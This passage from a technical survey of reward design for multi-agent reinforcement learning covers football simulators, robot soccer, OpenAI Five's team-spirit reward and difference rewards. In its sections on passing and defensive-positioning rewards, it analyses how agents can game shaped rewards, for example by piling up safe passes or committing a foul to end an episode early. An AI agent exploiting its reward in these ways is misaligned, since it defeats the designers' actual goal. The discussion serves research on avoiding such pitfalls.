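| QMIX | 30.2% | 17.0% | 25.6% |
| CDS | 30.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| CDS with EMU | 65.1% | 50.4% | 34.8% |
| CDS with EMTC | 94.5% | 72.1% | 48.0% |
| QPLEX | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| QPLEX with EMU | 50.2% | 25.0% | 37.9% |
| QPLEX with EMTC | 91.3% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with 16 test episodes each, so gaps of a few points mean little, but most of the gaps are far larger. In the 2023 benchmark, which set up the exercises somewhat differently, the best win rates were about 92, 89 and 87 per cent. By that rough comparison, EMTC does as well as the benchmark's best on the first exercise but worse on the counter-attacks.

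EMTC receives only the outcome reward from the simulator, but it builds its own progress rewards from memory. For each kind of situation, the memory records the best return that the team has ever achieved from there. When the team moves to a new state s′, it receives a bonus of

γ × (share of visits near s′ that led to success) × (best remembered return from s′ − current estimated value of s′)

Suppose γ is 0.99, the best remembered return from s′ is 0.9, the current estimate is 0.1 and half the visits led to success. The bonus is then 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.40, the same as four CHECKPOINT rewards. Unlike the CHECKPOINT reward, the bonus shrinks towards zero as the team improves and the estimate rises towards 0.9.

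EMU already used this bonus, but the remembered values can be misleading. The team may have scored once by luck, or the memory may not distinguish a good position from a bad one that looks similar. EMTC adds a check that the remembered values of successive states are consistent. If s′ has a remembered value of 0.9, the state just before it should have a value of about 0.89. If the remembered value of that earlier state is only 0.2, EMTC sharply reduces the bonus. Zhao and colleagues also train the memory to distinguish different situations.

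Such a memory is useful only if the agent has some successes to store. An untrained agent can occasionally score by chance in these exercises, but in a full match against a strong opponent it might score too rarely for the memory to help.

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves exploration without adding a bonus to the reward. When each player experiments separately, the team rarely tries a new plan that needs several players to change at once, such as a pass into space and the run to meet it. The method, S2Q, keeps track of the three best joint actions. During training, the players communicate so that they all try the same one, and they try the more promising ones more often. They don't need to communicate in test matches. In two passing exercises where only goals were rewarded, S2Q learned faster and finished with higher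 win rates than eight other methods.

Win rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on exercises with the same name, because the papers use different rewards. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SCORING alone on two exercises to make them harder. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps CHECKPOINT, as does *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a single attacker against defenders.

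Some researchers have also begun to vary the opponents. *SLICR* (2026) trains several defending teams for an attacker to face. All six defenders on a team receive +1 for winning the ball and −1 for conceding, plus a very small reward for particular behaviour, weighted by 0.001, to encourage different defensive styles. An attacker that beats a range of these teams is less likely to be exploiting a flaw in one program.

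Agents still tend to need more help to learn full matches. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that TiZero, which learned the eleven-a-side game from scratch, needed 45 days of training, a hand-made sequence of easier tasks, self-play and reward shaping. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) also trains eleven-a-side teams by self-play, using the SCORING reward plus exploration bonuses. In a different simulator, RoboCup 2D, the eleven-a-side experiments in *R2D-RL* (2026) combine a team reward for goals with a shaping reward and blocked actions.

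## Should progress rewards go to individual players or to the whole team?

In their football experiments, Song and colleagues gave every reward to the whole team, so a defender earned 0.1 when a winger carried the ball into a new region. A designer could instead reward only the winger. Individual rewards give each player clearer feedback but little reason to help its teammates. Team rewards match the team's aim better, but they are noisier and can let a player stay idle while its teammates earn the rewards. OpenAI's Dota 2 researchers began with mostly individual rewards and gradually shared more of them. The experimental evidence is better for starting with mostly individual rewards than for ending with fully shared ones.

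### Four forwards and no goalkeeper

*Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) compared the two kinds of reward in simulated robot football. Balch trained teams of four robots against a fixed team of three forwards and a goalkeeper. Each robot used Q-learning to choose among three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, getting behind it and moving to the back of the pitch. The robot could tell only whether it was behind the ball, so it had just nine possible policies.

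The team reward gave all four robots +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, while the individual reward gave the +1 or −1 only to the robot closest to the ball. Both are outcome rewards, so they differ only in who receives them. Balch ran ten trials of 100 games for each. Teams with the team reward won 6–4 on average, even counting the games at the start of training, and teams with the individual reward lost 4–6.

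Every robot given the individual reward became a forward. A robot that stayed back would often have been closest to the ball when the opponents scored, but rarely when its own team did, so it would have lost reward by defending. Teams given the team reward always ended up with one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two robots that kept trying to get behind the ball. But they took longer to settle, and after 100 games they were still making 0.25 policy changes per game, compared with 0.05 for the individually rewarded robots.

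The individual reward was crude, and adding a reward for blocking shots might have produced a goalkeeper. But the designer would have had to think of that role in advance, whereas the robots discovered it themselves under the team reward. Balch also used a team reward for a RoboCup simulation team, described in *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*.

A team reward produces specialists only if specialising improves the team's result. Suppose two players each divide one unit of effort between attack and defence, and the team's result is the lower of its two scores. If each score equals the effort of whichever player works harder at that task, two specialists get a result of 1, while two players who split their effort equally get 0.5. If each score is the sum of both players' efforts, both arrangements get 1, so specialising doesn't help. *When Is Diversity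 Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves that whether specialising helps depends on the curvature of the functions that turn effort into task scores and task scores into the team's reward.

### How noise grows with the size of the team

Team rewards are harder to learn from in large teams. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Bagnell and Ng demonstrate this with 400 agents that each choose between two actions. The right action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the wrong one with probability 0.2.

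In a team of 400 agents, an agent that chooses the right action raises both its own average reward and the team's average total by 0.6. But if the other 399 agents act at random, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 10. For the difference between the actions' average results to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 4 trials of each action if it observes its own reward, and about 2,200 if it observes only the team's total. In a team of ten, an agent that observes only the total would need about 54 trials of each action.

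A cleverer algorithm can do better than this simple comparison, but Bagnell and Ng prove that there is a limit. They consider n agents whose right action always earns 1 and whose wrong action always earns 0. The algorithm sees only the team's average reward, which can take just n + 1 values, so each trial gives it little information about n separate choices. In the worst case, getting within 0.05 of the best average takes at least

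(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, this is about 2,800 days. Bagnell and Ng's own rough figure, which ignores the logarithm, is 100,000 days. For ten football players, the formula gives less than one trial, so it places no useful limit on teams of that size.

If the algorithm also receives the individual rewards, the number of trials it needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. This result assumes that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and that the algorithm explores every local situation often enough. The algorithm uses the individual rewards to build a model of the whole system, then chooses the policy that is best for the team. The proof therefore supports giving the algorithm more information, but does not show that each agent should maximise its own reward.

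Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that learned only from rewards in their own neighbourhood. The task was to keep a ring of computers running by rebooting machines, which were more likely to fail if a neighbour had failed. These agents learned much faster than agents with the team reward, and they needed about the same number of examples in every network tested, including ones with over 100 agents. Bagnell and Ng caution that learning from local rewards may miss the best policy for the team, as it did with Balch's four forwards.

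### Players who stop contributing

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and another learns to do very little. In its example, two football players are both rewarded for their team's goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots produce worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

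Suppose the better player scores from 15 per cent of shots and the weaker one from 5 per cent, and a pass between them succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the weaker player, passing is worth 0.12 goals and shooting 0.05, so passing is the right choice for now. But a player that always passes never practises shooting, so it never learns to shoot as well as it could. An individual reward for shots on target would keep it practising.

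A player can also stop contributing because effort carries a penalty. Suppose helping subtracts 0.3 from a player's reward and earns the team 1, which four players share equally. The helper gets back only 0.25, so it does better by leaving the work to others, although helping would gain the team 0.7 overall. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes the resulting equilibrium, in which each agent contributes only until the penalty for doing more equals its own share of the extra output.

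Purely individual rewards can cause free riding too. In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) compares several ways of sharing rewards among six agents, with eight trials of each. When each agent kept its own reward, the agents left the cleaning to others and few apples grew. Sharing among all six worked better, and sharing within two teams of three or three teams of two worked better still. Small teams may give agents enough reason to clean while limiting the noise in their rewards.

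Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward but changed how the agents learn from it. Each agent has a network that estimates a value from its own observations, and training adjusts the networks so that the sum of these values predicts the team's return. Across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of each, this method did much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward, and much better than a single program that controlled both players.

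In one task, the team earned 3 points each time either player picked up an object and 5 each time either delivered one. The reward was the same whichever player acted, but each player's estimated value generally rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries. In the hardest version of this task, one player could still become lazy unless both used the same network. The method also has limits in football, where QMIX and QPLEX, later methods of this kind, did poorly on Song and colleagues' harder exercises.

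Another approach is to look for idle agents directly. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, estimated whether each agent's observations were causally related to the team reward and penalised agents whose observations were not. This improved the team's results and the agents' individual abilities.

### What OpenAI Five was rewarded for

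In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character that grows stronger by gaining experience and collecting gold to buy items. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and in that time the program OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero. It uses a copy of the same network for every hero. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public.

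In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) list more than 20 rewards, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero that gains them |
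| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | The hero that recovers |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

Members of the project chose these rewards at the start, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. They modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold.

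Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so they collect rewards much faster near the end. To keep training from concentrating on late play, the researchers then multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. After 40 minutes, the factor is about 0.13, so a barracks is worth 0.78 while a win is still worth 5.

They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one hero earns 1, each of its five opponents loses 0.2, so the two teams' rewards always add up to zero. A team therefore gets no net reward for collecting gold at the same rate as its opponents.

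### Team spirit

To control how much the heroes share, Berner and colleagues used a number called team spirit, written τ. If a hero earns ρ and the average for its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Each hero keeps what it earns at τ = 0, while all five receive the team's average at τ = 1. The table shows the rewards when one hero earns 1 and its teammates earn nothing, before the subtraction for the enemy team. The last column shows how much more a teammate must earn for a hero to benefit from giving up 1 to help that teammate.

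| Team spirit τ | The hero keeps | Each teammate gets | Teammate must earn more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

At τ = 0.3, a hero that considers only these rewards will almost never make a sacrifice for a teammate. At τ = 0.8, it will accept exchanges that greatly favour the team but still refuse those that favour it only slightly.

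During training, OpenAI Five raised τ, the share of each hero's reward that came from the team's average, from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted heroes to work for the team, but they found that a low τ made early training less noisy, giving each hero clearer feedback while it learned to move and fight.

They tested this in small training runs that lasted about a week and used an eighth as much data per update as Rerun, a later full-scale training run. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Up to a rating of about 125, the heroes learned fastest with τ = 0. Runs with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook those with τ = 0, and τ = 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

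This is fair evidence that heroes should share little of their reward at first and more later. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best late in training, but these runs ended too early to test that. They also could not repeat every experiment, though four identical baseline runs differed by only about 2 points.

Berner and colleagues trained Rerun from scratch with the final version of the game and began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five although τ never reached the planned value of 1, so full sharing wasn't necessary to reach that level. This doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, however, because Rerun had other advantages, including a settled design from the start.

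Less sharing may also have caused a problem in Rerun. The program got worse when the heroes began to use Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that a teammate or an enemy can then pick up. In the original run, the researchers had added this item only after τ reached 1. They suspect that when heroes shared less, the item made rewards too variable for the program to predict, but they did not test this.

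Even at τ = 1, the heroes maximise the team's total reward, which includes gold and towers, rather than its chance of winning. While debugging, one researcher found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the program win about 55 per cent of games against its previous version. This change barely affected the shaped reward, which is probably why training had missed it.

*Megaverse* (2021) also tested team spirit, with teams of two and four agents in eight three-dimensional tasks, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion training steps. This helped only in a task where agents stacked boxes into a tower and earned far more for higher boxes. Without sharing, they competed to place boxes, and teams of four did worse than one agent alone. In the other seven tasks, sharing made no difference or hurt performance. In two of them, exploring a maze and collecting objects, agents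 could do well while ignoring each other, so sharing mostly added noise. With only three runs per setting, small differences mean little, but the results suggest that sharing is most useful when agents would otherwise get in each other's way.

### Learning from wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues also trained a team with no progress rewards. Every hero received the same reward for the final result, so none had a reason to put its own gold or safety ahead of winning. The team reached a rating of 155, well above the rating of about 100 for a hand-coded program that could beat beginners. The team needed far more training data than one trained with the full set of rewards. It played less effectively early in games but learned to coordinate fights near the end.

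Slow credit assignment would explain the weak early play. The effect of a decision in the fifth minute is hard to detect after 40 minutes of noisy play, while a decision in a late fight can determine the result almost immediately.

The researchers also had to extend the effective horizon from 180 seconds in the comparison run to an hour. This raised the discounted value of a win 45 minutes away from less than a millionth of its full value to about 47 per cent. The two runs differed in both reward and discount factor, and the longer horizon may account for some of the slower learning by making returns noisier.

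Self-play probably also helped. The program played mostly against the current version of itself, and every completed game has a winner, so even a beginner wins about half the time. A football team that learns against a strong built-in opponent may score far less often.

The run shows that five agents can learn to coordinate from a single shared outcome reward. Because it was small, it doesn't show whether a full-scale run would eventually have matched OpenAI Five or stopped improving at a much lower level. The team's rating was about 100 points below that of the version that beat the champions, but that version had far more training, so the gap doesn't measure how much progress rewards help.

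### Rewarding each player's contribution

A difference reward gives each player individual feedback while keeping the team's aim. It is the team's result minus what the result would have been without that player:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G(z) is the team's reward for what happened, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the reward it would have received without player i's contribution. Designers often replace the player's action with a default one, such as standing still, rather than removing the player.

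In the earlier example, a striker scores from a midfielder's pass while a defender wanders out of position. Difference rewards give the striker and the midfielder 1 each, because the goal depended on both of them. The defender receives 0, because the goal would have happened anyway.

*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) gives two reasons why difference rewards work. Subtracting the imagined result removes much of the noise from teammates, and any action that raises a player's difference reward also raises the team's reward. The second property holds because the player's actual choice doesn't affect the imagined result. Potential-based shaping is safe for a similar reason, since the total it adds doesn't depend on the agent's choices. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues,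 combines the two methods.

Difference rewards have a weakness when players duplicate each other's work. If two defenders mark the same attacker and either could stop the attack alone, each receives 0 because the team would do just as well without that player. But if both leave at once, the team concedes.

Difference rewards also require an estimate of what the team's reward would have been if one player had acted differently. A designer with a simulator can replay the moment with that player's action changed, but this takes extra computation for every player, and the consequences of a football pass may take many steps to appear. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes several alternatives. One is to learn an approximation of the reward function and use it to calculate the differences. The well-known COMA algorithm instead learns to estimate the team's future return, and compares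 the estimate for the action a player took with the estimates for other actions the player could have taken.

Researchers now use similar methods to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a team in which one model thinks about a problem and another solves it. The first model's reward depends on how much better the team's answer is than the answer the second model gives alone.

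The gains from giving agents individual credit vary between studies. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared difference rewards with a simple average across agents. The correct answer came first 40 per cent of the time with difference rewards and 39 per cent with the average, a gap too small to be strong evidence. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) found a larger benefit in a team with a planner and workers. On one set of questions, accuracy was 47.0 per cent for the baseline, 47.6 when only the planner received credit for its own contribution, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when both did.

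### How recent teams share rewards

Football researchers still often give progress rewards to the whole team. *QLLM* (2025) rewards every player when one of them carries the ball closer to goal. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) also gives all teammates the rewards it uses to encourage different playing styles, whichever player earned them.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) combines individual and team rewards in a three-a-side game. Each player earns a small reward for moving towards the ball, and the whole team earns a larger one when the ball moves towards the opponent's goal. This is similar to team spirit, except that the balance between the rewards stays fixed during training. The individual reward teaches a basic skill, and its small size limits the harm if all three players chase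 the ball.

A team reward can also depend on the member that is furthest behind. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones to reach their goals together, with a bonus proportional to the progress of the least advanced drone. A drone can't increase this bonus by getting further ahead of the others. The same rule would suit an offside trap in football, where every defender needs to move up, but not an attack in which one player makes a run while the others hold their positions.

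Other researchers try to learn individual rewards from the team's results. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares complete episodes by their outcomes and uses the comparisons to estimate a reward for each agent at every step. This avoids choosing progress rewards by hand, but the method learns nothing if all the episodes have the same outcome.

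Individual credit may not be necessary if there is enough training data. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents and gave every agent the same credit for the team's result. The average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. They also cite earlier research in which agents trained with PPO on a team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods designed to separate each agent's contribution. This fits Bagnell and Ng's formula, which implies no serious obstacle for a team of nine, although the noise can still increase the amount of training needed.

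## Can teamwork be rewarded directly?

Sharing rewards, as OpenAI Five did through team spirit, gives players a reason to help each other but no guidance on how to do it. A designer can also directly reward behaviour that looks like teamwork, such as passing, spreading out or setting up a goal. Such rewards can change how a team plays, but there is little evidence that they help it win. In the most direct comparison, simulated humanoid footballers that received extra rewards for coordination played worse than those that did not. Several teams have learned to pass without being rewarded for it, mostly in games with only two players on a side. Rewarding good defensive positioning has produced better results, though only in one small study.

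### How simulated humanoids learned to play in pairs

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained two-a-side teams at DeepMind. Each player moves a realistic body by setting 56 joint positions about 33 times a second, so it has to learn to stand and run before passing is any use. Training had three stages:

1. Agents imitated about an hour and three-quarters of motion-capture recordings of human footballers. This produced a fixed controller that turns a general intention into joint movements.
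2. Other agents used the controller to learn four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a target. The researchers condensed each skill into a model of typical behaviour.
3. Populations of 16 agents played matches against each other, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the drill models.

The standard reward in the third stage had four parts, none of which rewarded passing itself. Players received +1 when their team scored and −1 when it conceded. The player on each team closest to the ball was also rewarded for moving towards it, and players were rewarded when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal.

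Population-based training adjusted the weight and discount factor of each reward by repeatedly replacing the agent that had the worst match results with an altered copy of another agent. The progress rewards therefore influenced what each agent learned, but only wins, draws and losses determined which agents were replaced.

### Adding rewards for passing and spacing

Liu and colleagues also trained a version with two extra rewards, one given to a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate and the other given to the pair for spreading out to control more of the pitch. They trained three populations of each version and rated the players in matches against 13 fixed opponents that took no part in training.

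| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and standard rewards | Highest ratings, similar in all three populations |
| The same, plus the two coordination rewards | Good, but generally below the standard version |
| Drills and rewards for goals only | Very poor: players scored but could not get up after a fall |
| Standard rewards without drills | Poor: players rolled along the floor or fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |

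The best player trained with coordination rewards ran, got up and controlled the ball about as well as the best standard player, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 per cent more slowly. Passing naturally causes some slowing, because a sideways pass gains no ground, so the lower ratings are better evidence of worse play than the slowdown is. Most of the other statistics hardly changed, so the players became somewhat less direct without clearly improving their teamwork much.

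Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the rewards conflict. The reward for moving the ball towards goal is 10 for a kick straight at goal at 10 metres per second, but only 5 for an equally fast pass to a teammate 60 degrees to one side. The second is that the extra rewards made good settings harder to find. Each reward has a weight and a discount factor, so going from four rewards to six raises the number of these settings from 8 to 12, and a population of 16 may be too small to explore them.

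The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the loss. Training could have recovered the standard version by reducing the weights of the two new rewards almost to zero, so a perfect search should have done no worse. A larger population might therefore do as well as the standard version, but that wouldn't show that coordination rewards are useful. The experiment added both rewards together, so we can't tell whether the passing reward or the spacing reward did more harm. Devlin's takeaway experiments suggest that spacing rewards can help in larger games.

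### Passing for its own sake

The trouble with paying for passes is that a pass is only a means to a goal. Suppose a team has time for either five safe passes between its defenders, which always succeed, or one attacking pass. The attacking pass reaches the striker 40 per cent of the time and leads to a goal 20 per cent of the time. A goal earns 1, a completed pass earns w and a failed pass costs w. The two choices are then worth

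- safe passes: 5w
- attacking pass: 0.2 + 0.4w − 0.6w = 0.2 − 0.2w

When w is above about 0.04, the team gets more reward by keeping the ball at the back than by attacking. Setting w to 0.1, the size of one CHECKPOINT reward, therefore produces a team that passes a lot and doesn't attack.

An assist reward avoids this because it is given only for a pass that leads directly to a goal. One example in Song and colleagues' benchmark paper adds 0.3 for an assist. In their eleven-a-side study, they assigned the reward to the moment of the pass, so the learning algorithm didn't have to trace the reward back to an earlier action.

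Even an assist reward distorts some choices. If a player can shoot with a 25 per cent chance of scoring or pass to a teammate with a 20 per cent chance, shooting is better for the team. But with an extra 0.3 for an assist, passing is worth 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 and shooting 0.25, so the player passes. The distortion is limited, because the player will never prefer a pass if the teammate's chance of scoring is less than about 77 per cent of the player's own.

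The bigger drawback is that a team must score before anyone can earn an assist, so rewarding assists doesn't help beginners. Beginners can earn a reward for every completed pass, but they can also collect it without attacking.

Beginners may still need some help, because players who experiment separately may settle on dribbling before they ever see a good pass. But the full-match teams that relied on one dribbler were already winning, and a reward for passing might have made them easier to beat, even if their play looked better.

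### Rewarding the shape of a defence

In *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023) rewarded good positioning instead of particular actions. In Google Research Football, four learning defenders and a stationary goalkeeper faced six attackers controlled by the game's built-in program. An episode ended with a goal, a foul or the ball going out of play.

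The reward combined the goal difference with a measure of how dangerous the situation was at each step. Two models from football analysis supply this measure. A pitch-control model, based on the chance that a pass to each place would succeed, estimates how likely the attackers are to control the ball there. A second model estimates how valuable possession would be in that place. The danger is the sum over the whole pitch:

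danger = Σ (attackers' chance of control) × (value of possession)

For example, suppose the pitch is divided into three zones where possession is worth 0.3, 0.05 and 0.01. If the attackers have a 50 per cent chance of controlling each zone, the danger is 0.18. Now suppose a defender drops back, which cuts the attackers' chance to 20 per cent in the most valuable zone but raises it to 80 per cent in the middle one. The danger falls to about 0.11. Once the most valuable zone is well covered, another defender there adds little, so the measure also gives players a reason to take different positions.

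Gu and colleagues compared this reward with goal difference alone, using Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition method for both. They trained five runs of each for 2 million steps. The table shows the average goal difference per episode, where numbers closer to zero are better for the defence.

| Built-in attackers | Goal difference alone | With the positioning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.12 | −0.07 |
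| Medium | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Hard | −0.40 | −0.15 |

The positioning reward helped most against the hard attackers. In an episode that Gu and colleagues examined, the defenders trained on goal difference all rushed at the player with the ball and left open space behind them. With the positioning reward, one centre-back challenged while the other covered.

That is good teamwork, and the players had to find it themselves because the reward doesn't assign those roles. But the small gap against easy attackers could be chance, and the study covers only defending. The added reward is also not a change in potential, so it could alter the best policy. For instance, if the reward penalizes danger at every step, the defenders can gain by committing a foul to end the episode early.

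### A playing style is not the same as strength

Song and colleagues list several rewards for shaping how a football team plays. The table gives their values before the designer multiplies them by a weight.

| Reward | How a player earns it | Behaviour it should encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Ball–player distance | Loses more the further it is from the ball | Pressing the opponents |
| Possession | +1 for winning the ball, −1 for losing it | Keeping the ball |
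| Passing | +1 for a successful pass, −1 for a failed one | Accurate passing |
| Assist | +1 for a pass that leads directly to a goal | Setting up goals |
| Role-weighted goals | Forwards take half the penalty for conceding, and defenders get half the reward for scoring | Keeping a formation |

The clearest result comes from the ball–player distance reward. Teams trained with it at a weight of 0.1 learned to chase the ball as a group in both five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches. Song and colleagues don't trace their passing teams to the passing reward in the same way. Most of those teams began as "exploiters", agents trained to beat one particular team. The researchers noticed that they passed well and chose them for further training. Because the researchers also picked out promising teams and corrected bad habits by hand along the way, the collection shows what styles are possible but doesn't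 test each reward in a controlled way.

*Diversity is Strength* (2023) also trains several agents with different extra rewards. One receives 0.0003 for holding the ball, to make it more cautious, and another receives 0.1 for a "secondary attack", to improve its passing. A goal is worth 1 and a win 2. If the agent earned the holding reward on every step of a 3,000-step match, it would total 0.9, nearly as much as a goal.

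Passing statistics alone can favour the weaker team. Song and colleagues found the simulator's built-in opponent strong in passing and possession but weak in other skills, and their dribbling teams beat it easily at five-a-side.

Strength also depends on the opponent. As with Kurach and colleagues' agents, in a series of teams trained with the ball-distance reward, the second team beat the first but lost to the built-in opponent. By the eleventh round of training against a mixture of earlier teams, the newest team beat all the others. It still pressed as a group, so a style reward need not prevent a team from becoming strong, but the varied opponents probably contributed more to its strength. Song and colleagues used the style rewards only to get a range of teams started, then switched to SCORING alone so that only goals would constrain what the teams learned.

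### Measuring cooperation without counting wins

If neither a win rate nor a pass count is enough, researchers need several measures with different weaknesses. Song and colleagues built a tool that divides each match into periods between goals, divides those periods into spells of possession, and identifies which players had the ball in each spell. It can count passes, assists and interceptions, and calculate the average number of passes in a move. Liu and colleagues counted passes of at least 5 metres. By the end of training, these made up 6 per cent of their players' touches.

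A team can pass the ball and still show poor teamwork away from it. *R2D-RL* shows recordings of trained eleven-a-side teams in which players win the ball, pass and advance, while some teammates far from the ball keep running in a fixed direction.

Spacing measures capture what those other players do. Liu and colleagues define division of labour as

1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

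If at least one player is near the ball 80 per cent of the time and both are there 12 per cent of the time, the score is 0.85. The humanoids' score fell during the first day of training, as both players chased the ball, then rose above 0.85. A player who wandered off and did nothing would also raise this score, so Liu and colleagues added a second measure from the analysis of human football. It multiplies the chance that a pass reaches a player by the chance of scoring from there. This measure also rose during training.

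To test whether players responded to each other, the researchers moved one object at a time to a random place and measured how much a player's choice of action changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than 5 times as much effect. So the players had begun to take account of their teammates, though a player can react to a teammate without helping.

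A staged situation tested this more directly. One player started deep in its own half with the ball, and its teammate waited on the left or right wing. A passer that ignored its teammate would kick towards the correct side about half the time. The trained players kicked towards the correct side 60 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

None of these measures was part of the standard reward, which makes the improvements better evidence of cooperation. If a designer rewards players for spreading out, a high spacing score shows only that they learned to earn that reward. Each humanoid's teammate was always a copy of itself, so the results don't show how well it would cooperate with an unfamiliar teammate.

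### Robot football in 2025 and 2026

Recent work with physical robots has mostly changed the training conditions rather than the reward for cooperation. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of small humanoid robots in a very simple simulator. When the simulator was too realistic, the agents learned to play alone and never experienced the teamwork they were supposed to learn.

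Labiosa and Hanna's solution was to make the simulation less realistic. They made the robots about four times their real size, halved the width of the goal and removed the one-second delay before a kick. On the physical robots, agents trained this way scored in 90 per cent of trials without a defender, compared with 33 per cent for agents trained with robots of realistic size. In a more detailed simulator with a defender, they scored in 81 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent for agents trained with full-sized goals. The researchers measured goals rather than passes, so better individual play may explain some of the gain. Still, a designer can sometimes deal with the discovery problem by changing the simulation, without adding a reward that agents might exploit.

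In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), Su, Gao and colleagues trained two four-legged robots to attack against one defender. The attackers learned to pass with no explicit reward for coordination. Simpler simulated players had done the same in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019). In simulation, one attacker also learned to block the defender's path while the other moved the ball forward. The physical robots passed and scored against a defender that only chased the ball, and in another game a robot set up a goal for a human teammate.

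The reward encouraged teamwork indirectly. The robots lost points when they got too close to each other or other robots, and when an opponent was near the ball, which encouraged them to spread out and move the ball away from the defender. Only the attacker closest to the ball was rewarded for approaching it, so the other had less reason to chase it. Training against a growing collection of earlier defenders probably also helped, because Su and colleagues found that the attackers learned to choose between passing and running alone based on how the defender reacted.

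Su and colleagues had taught the robots to stop and control an incoming pass, but the robots dropped this skill during training because it was faster to keep the ball moving and dribble or shoot straight away. A designer might have given a bonus for every controlled pass, which would have encouraged the slower style. The robots' teamwork was also less effective when the attackers started from a wider area. They won 69 per cent of these simulated games, compared with 89 per cent from familiar starting positions.

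The robot team B-Human, which won every football event it entered in 2026, uses a designed rule to choose its passes. As *B-Human '26* (2026) describes it, the player with the ball estimates, for each teammate except the goalkeeper, the probability that a pass would succeed and the probability that the teammate would then score. It multiplies the two, adds a small bonus for its previous choice to avoid constant switching, and passes only if a direct shot is less likely to produce a goal. Ignoring the bonus, a pass with an 80 per cent chance of success to a teammate with a 30 per cent chance of scoring has a 24 per cent chance of producing a goal, so the player would pass if its own chance of scoring were 20 per cent and shoot if it were 30 per cent.

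## Should training start with progress rewards and end with outcome rewards?

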